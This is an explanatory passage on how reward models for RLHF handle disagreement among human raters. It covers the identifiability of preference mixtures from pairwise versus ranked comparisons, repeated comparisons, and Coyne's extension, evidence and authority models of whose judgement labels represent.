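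A drawback of majority voting is that a pair that splits three to two looks the same in training as one that splits five to none. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on every rater's label instead and, like Siththaranjan and colleagues, learning a distribution of rewards for each response. Their models were better than standard reward models at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

### Can comparisons reveal the groups?

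If developers knew which groups of raters existed, they could train a reward model for each. But most datasets don't record who made each choice, so developers would have to infer the groups from the choices.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that a limited number of pairwise comparisons from each rater is not enough, in general, to identify the mix of preferences among raters, even with an unlimited number of raters. Rankings of three or more responses can identify that mix.

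Adding a third response can help reveal disagreement between raters. Suppose half of all raters add 2 to a response's reward for every extra paragraph, and the other half subtract 2. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length. But if raters choose their favourite among answers of one, two and three paragraphs, Luce's rule gives 44% of the votes to the shortest, 12% to the middle one and 44% to the longest. If nobody cared about length, each answer would get a third.

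*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) gives a more positive result for a narrower case, in which there are exactly two types of rater and each follows the Bradley–Terry model. Pairwise choices can then identify both sets of rewards, except at special values that would almost never come up if the rewards were drawn at random. Procaccia and colleagues note that this requires enough different responses. They prove that with only two raters and two responses, even an estimate of the average reward can be wrong by any amount. For example, response A beats response B 60% of the time if both raters have a reward gap of 0.41 in A's favor, but also if one has a gap of 10 and the other a gap of −1.39. The average gap is 0.41 in the first case and 4.3 in the second.

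The two results are compatible because the optimistic one limits raters to two types and allows exceptions. The evenly divided raters in the length example are one of those exceptions. In practice, it would probably take a great deal of data to separate the types in a mixture close to an exception, and raters may not fall into two types.

Developers can also learn more by asking the same people again. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the overall split on each pair. Three very different groups of raters could produce the same 60/40 split between A and B:

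| Raters | Two raters disagree | A rater contradicts their own earlier choice | Raters who would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A and 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Repeated comparisons show how much of the disagreement is lasting. Saravanan and colleagues measure this by how much the tendency to choose A varies between raters, and prove that it equals twice the difference between the first two columns. Letting raters decline to choose shows how many have no preference. Developers need both repeated comparisons and the option to decline to tell all these cases apart, though they can limit the repeats to a small part of the data.

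This method assumes that a rater's first answer affects the second only through the rater's preference. If raters instead remember their first choice and repeat it, people with no firm preference can look as if they firmly disagree with each other. The method also assumes that people without a preference choose at random when forced to pick. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated data built to match their assumptions. They add that a lasting disagreement isn't necessarily one that developers should respect.

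### Whose judgement the reward should represent

Even if developers knew exactly who prefers what, they would still have to decide how to handle the disagreement. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right choice depends on why raters' judgements should count, and distinguishes three possible reasons.

- **Extension:** Raters apply the developers' own standards to cases that the developers don't have time to judge.
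- **Evidence:** Raters provide information about something else, either a fact or what a community believes.
- **Authority:** Raters help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider population.

Suppose 100 raters compare only A and B, and 60 choose A.

Under the extension model, the correct label is the one the developers would choose. If they would choose A, the other 40 raters made a mistake or the instructions were unclear. If they would choose B, the majority is wrong, and the developers have no reason to defer to it. Majority vote is still a sensible way to combine labels here, because the labels are meant to reflect a single set of standards and disagreement is mostly noise.

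If the raters' choices are evidence about a fact, such as which answer is less likely to cause an injury, the same split can be very strong evidence. Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and A and B were equally likely to be safer beforehand. The odds that A is safer are then 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1. But the raters may share a misconception about wiring. If the electricians among them all chose B, developers should probably believe the electricians.

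If the raters are evidence about what the community thinks, they should be a representative sample, and developers should keep the 60/40 split as the result instead of picking a winner. A Bradley–Terry reward preserves this split when fitted to A and B alone, but predicts 42% for A when C is included.

Under the authority model, the 40 raters have lost a vote, but that doesn't make them mistaken. Coyne treats majority rule, which would favour A, as a natural starting point, but says that choosing a rule requires further moral argument. Losing is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and sometimes win. If the same 40% lost every vote about safety warnings, the case for a compromise such as B would be stronger.

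These models also affect how developers should choose and check raters. OpenAI picked InstructGPT's raters partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings, which makes sense under extension but would undermine any claim that the raters represented the public. Agreement between raters is a reasonable check under extension or for evidence about facts, but a poor one under authority or for evidence about public opinion, where an accurate result may include a lot of disagreement. The question raters are asked can also depend on the model. "Which best fits company policy?" suits extension, while asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer leaves the decision to raters.

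Coyne agrees that a single contract rater has no authority over the company that pays them. A representative group of raters might have some if the developers have agreed to follow its decisions, much as a government can set up an independent agency to supervise it. Few companies have explicitly agreed to this, so the authority model seems to describe what developers could build more than what most do now.

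Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and using a suitable model for each. For the light switch, developers could ask electricians whether the steps are safe, ask a representative group how many warnings people should see, and apply their own policy on when to refuse. A rater who just chooses between A and B has to answer the first two questions at once, and the label doesn't show which one decided the choice.
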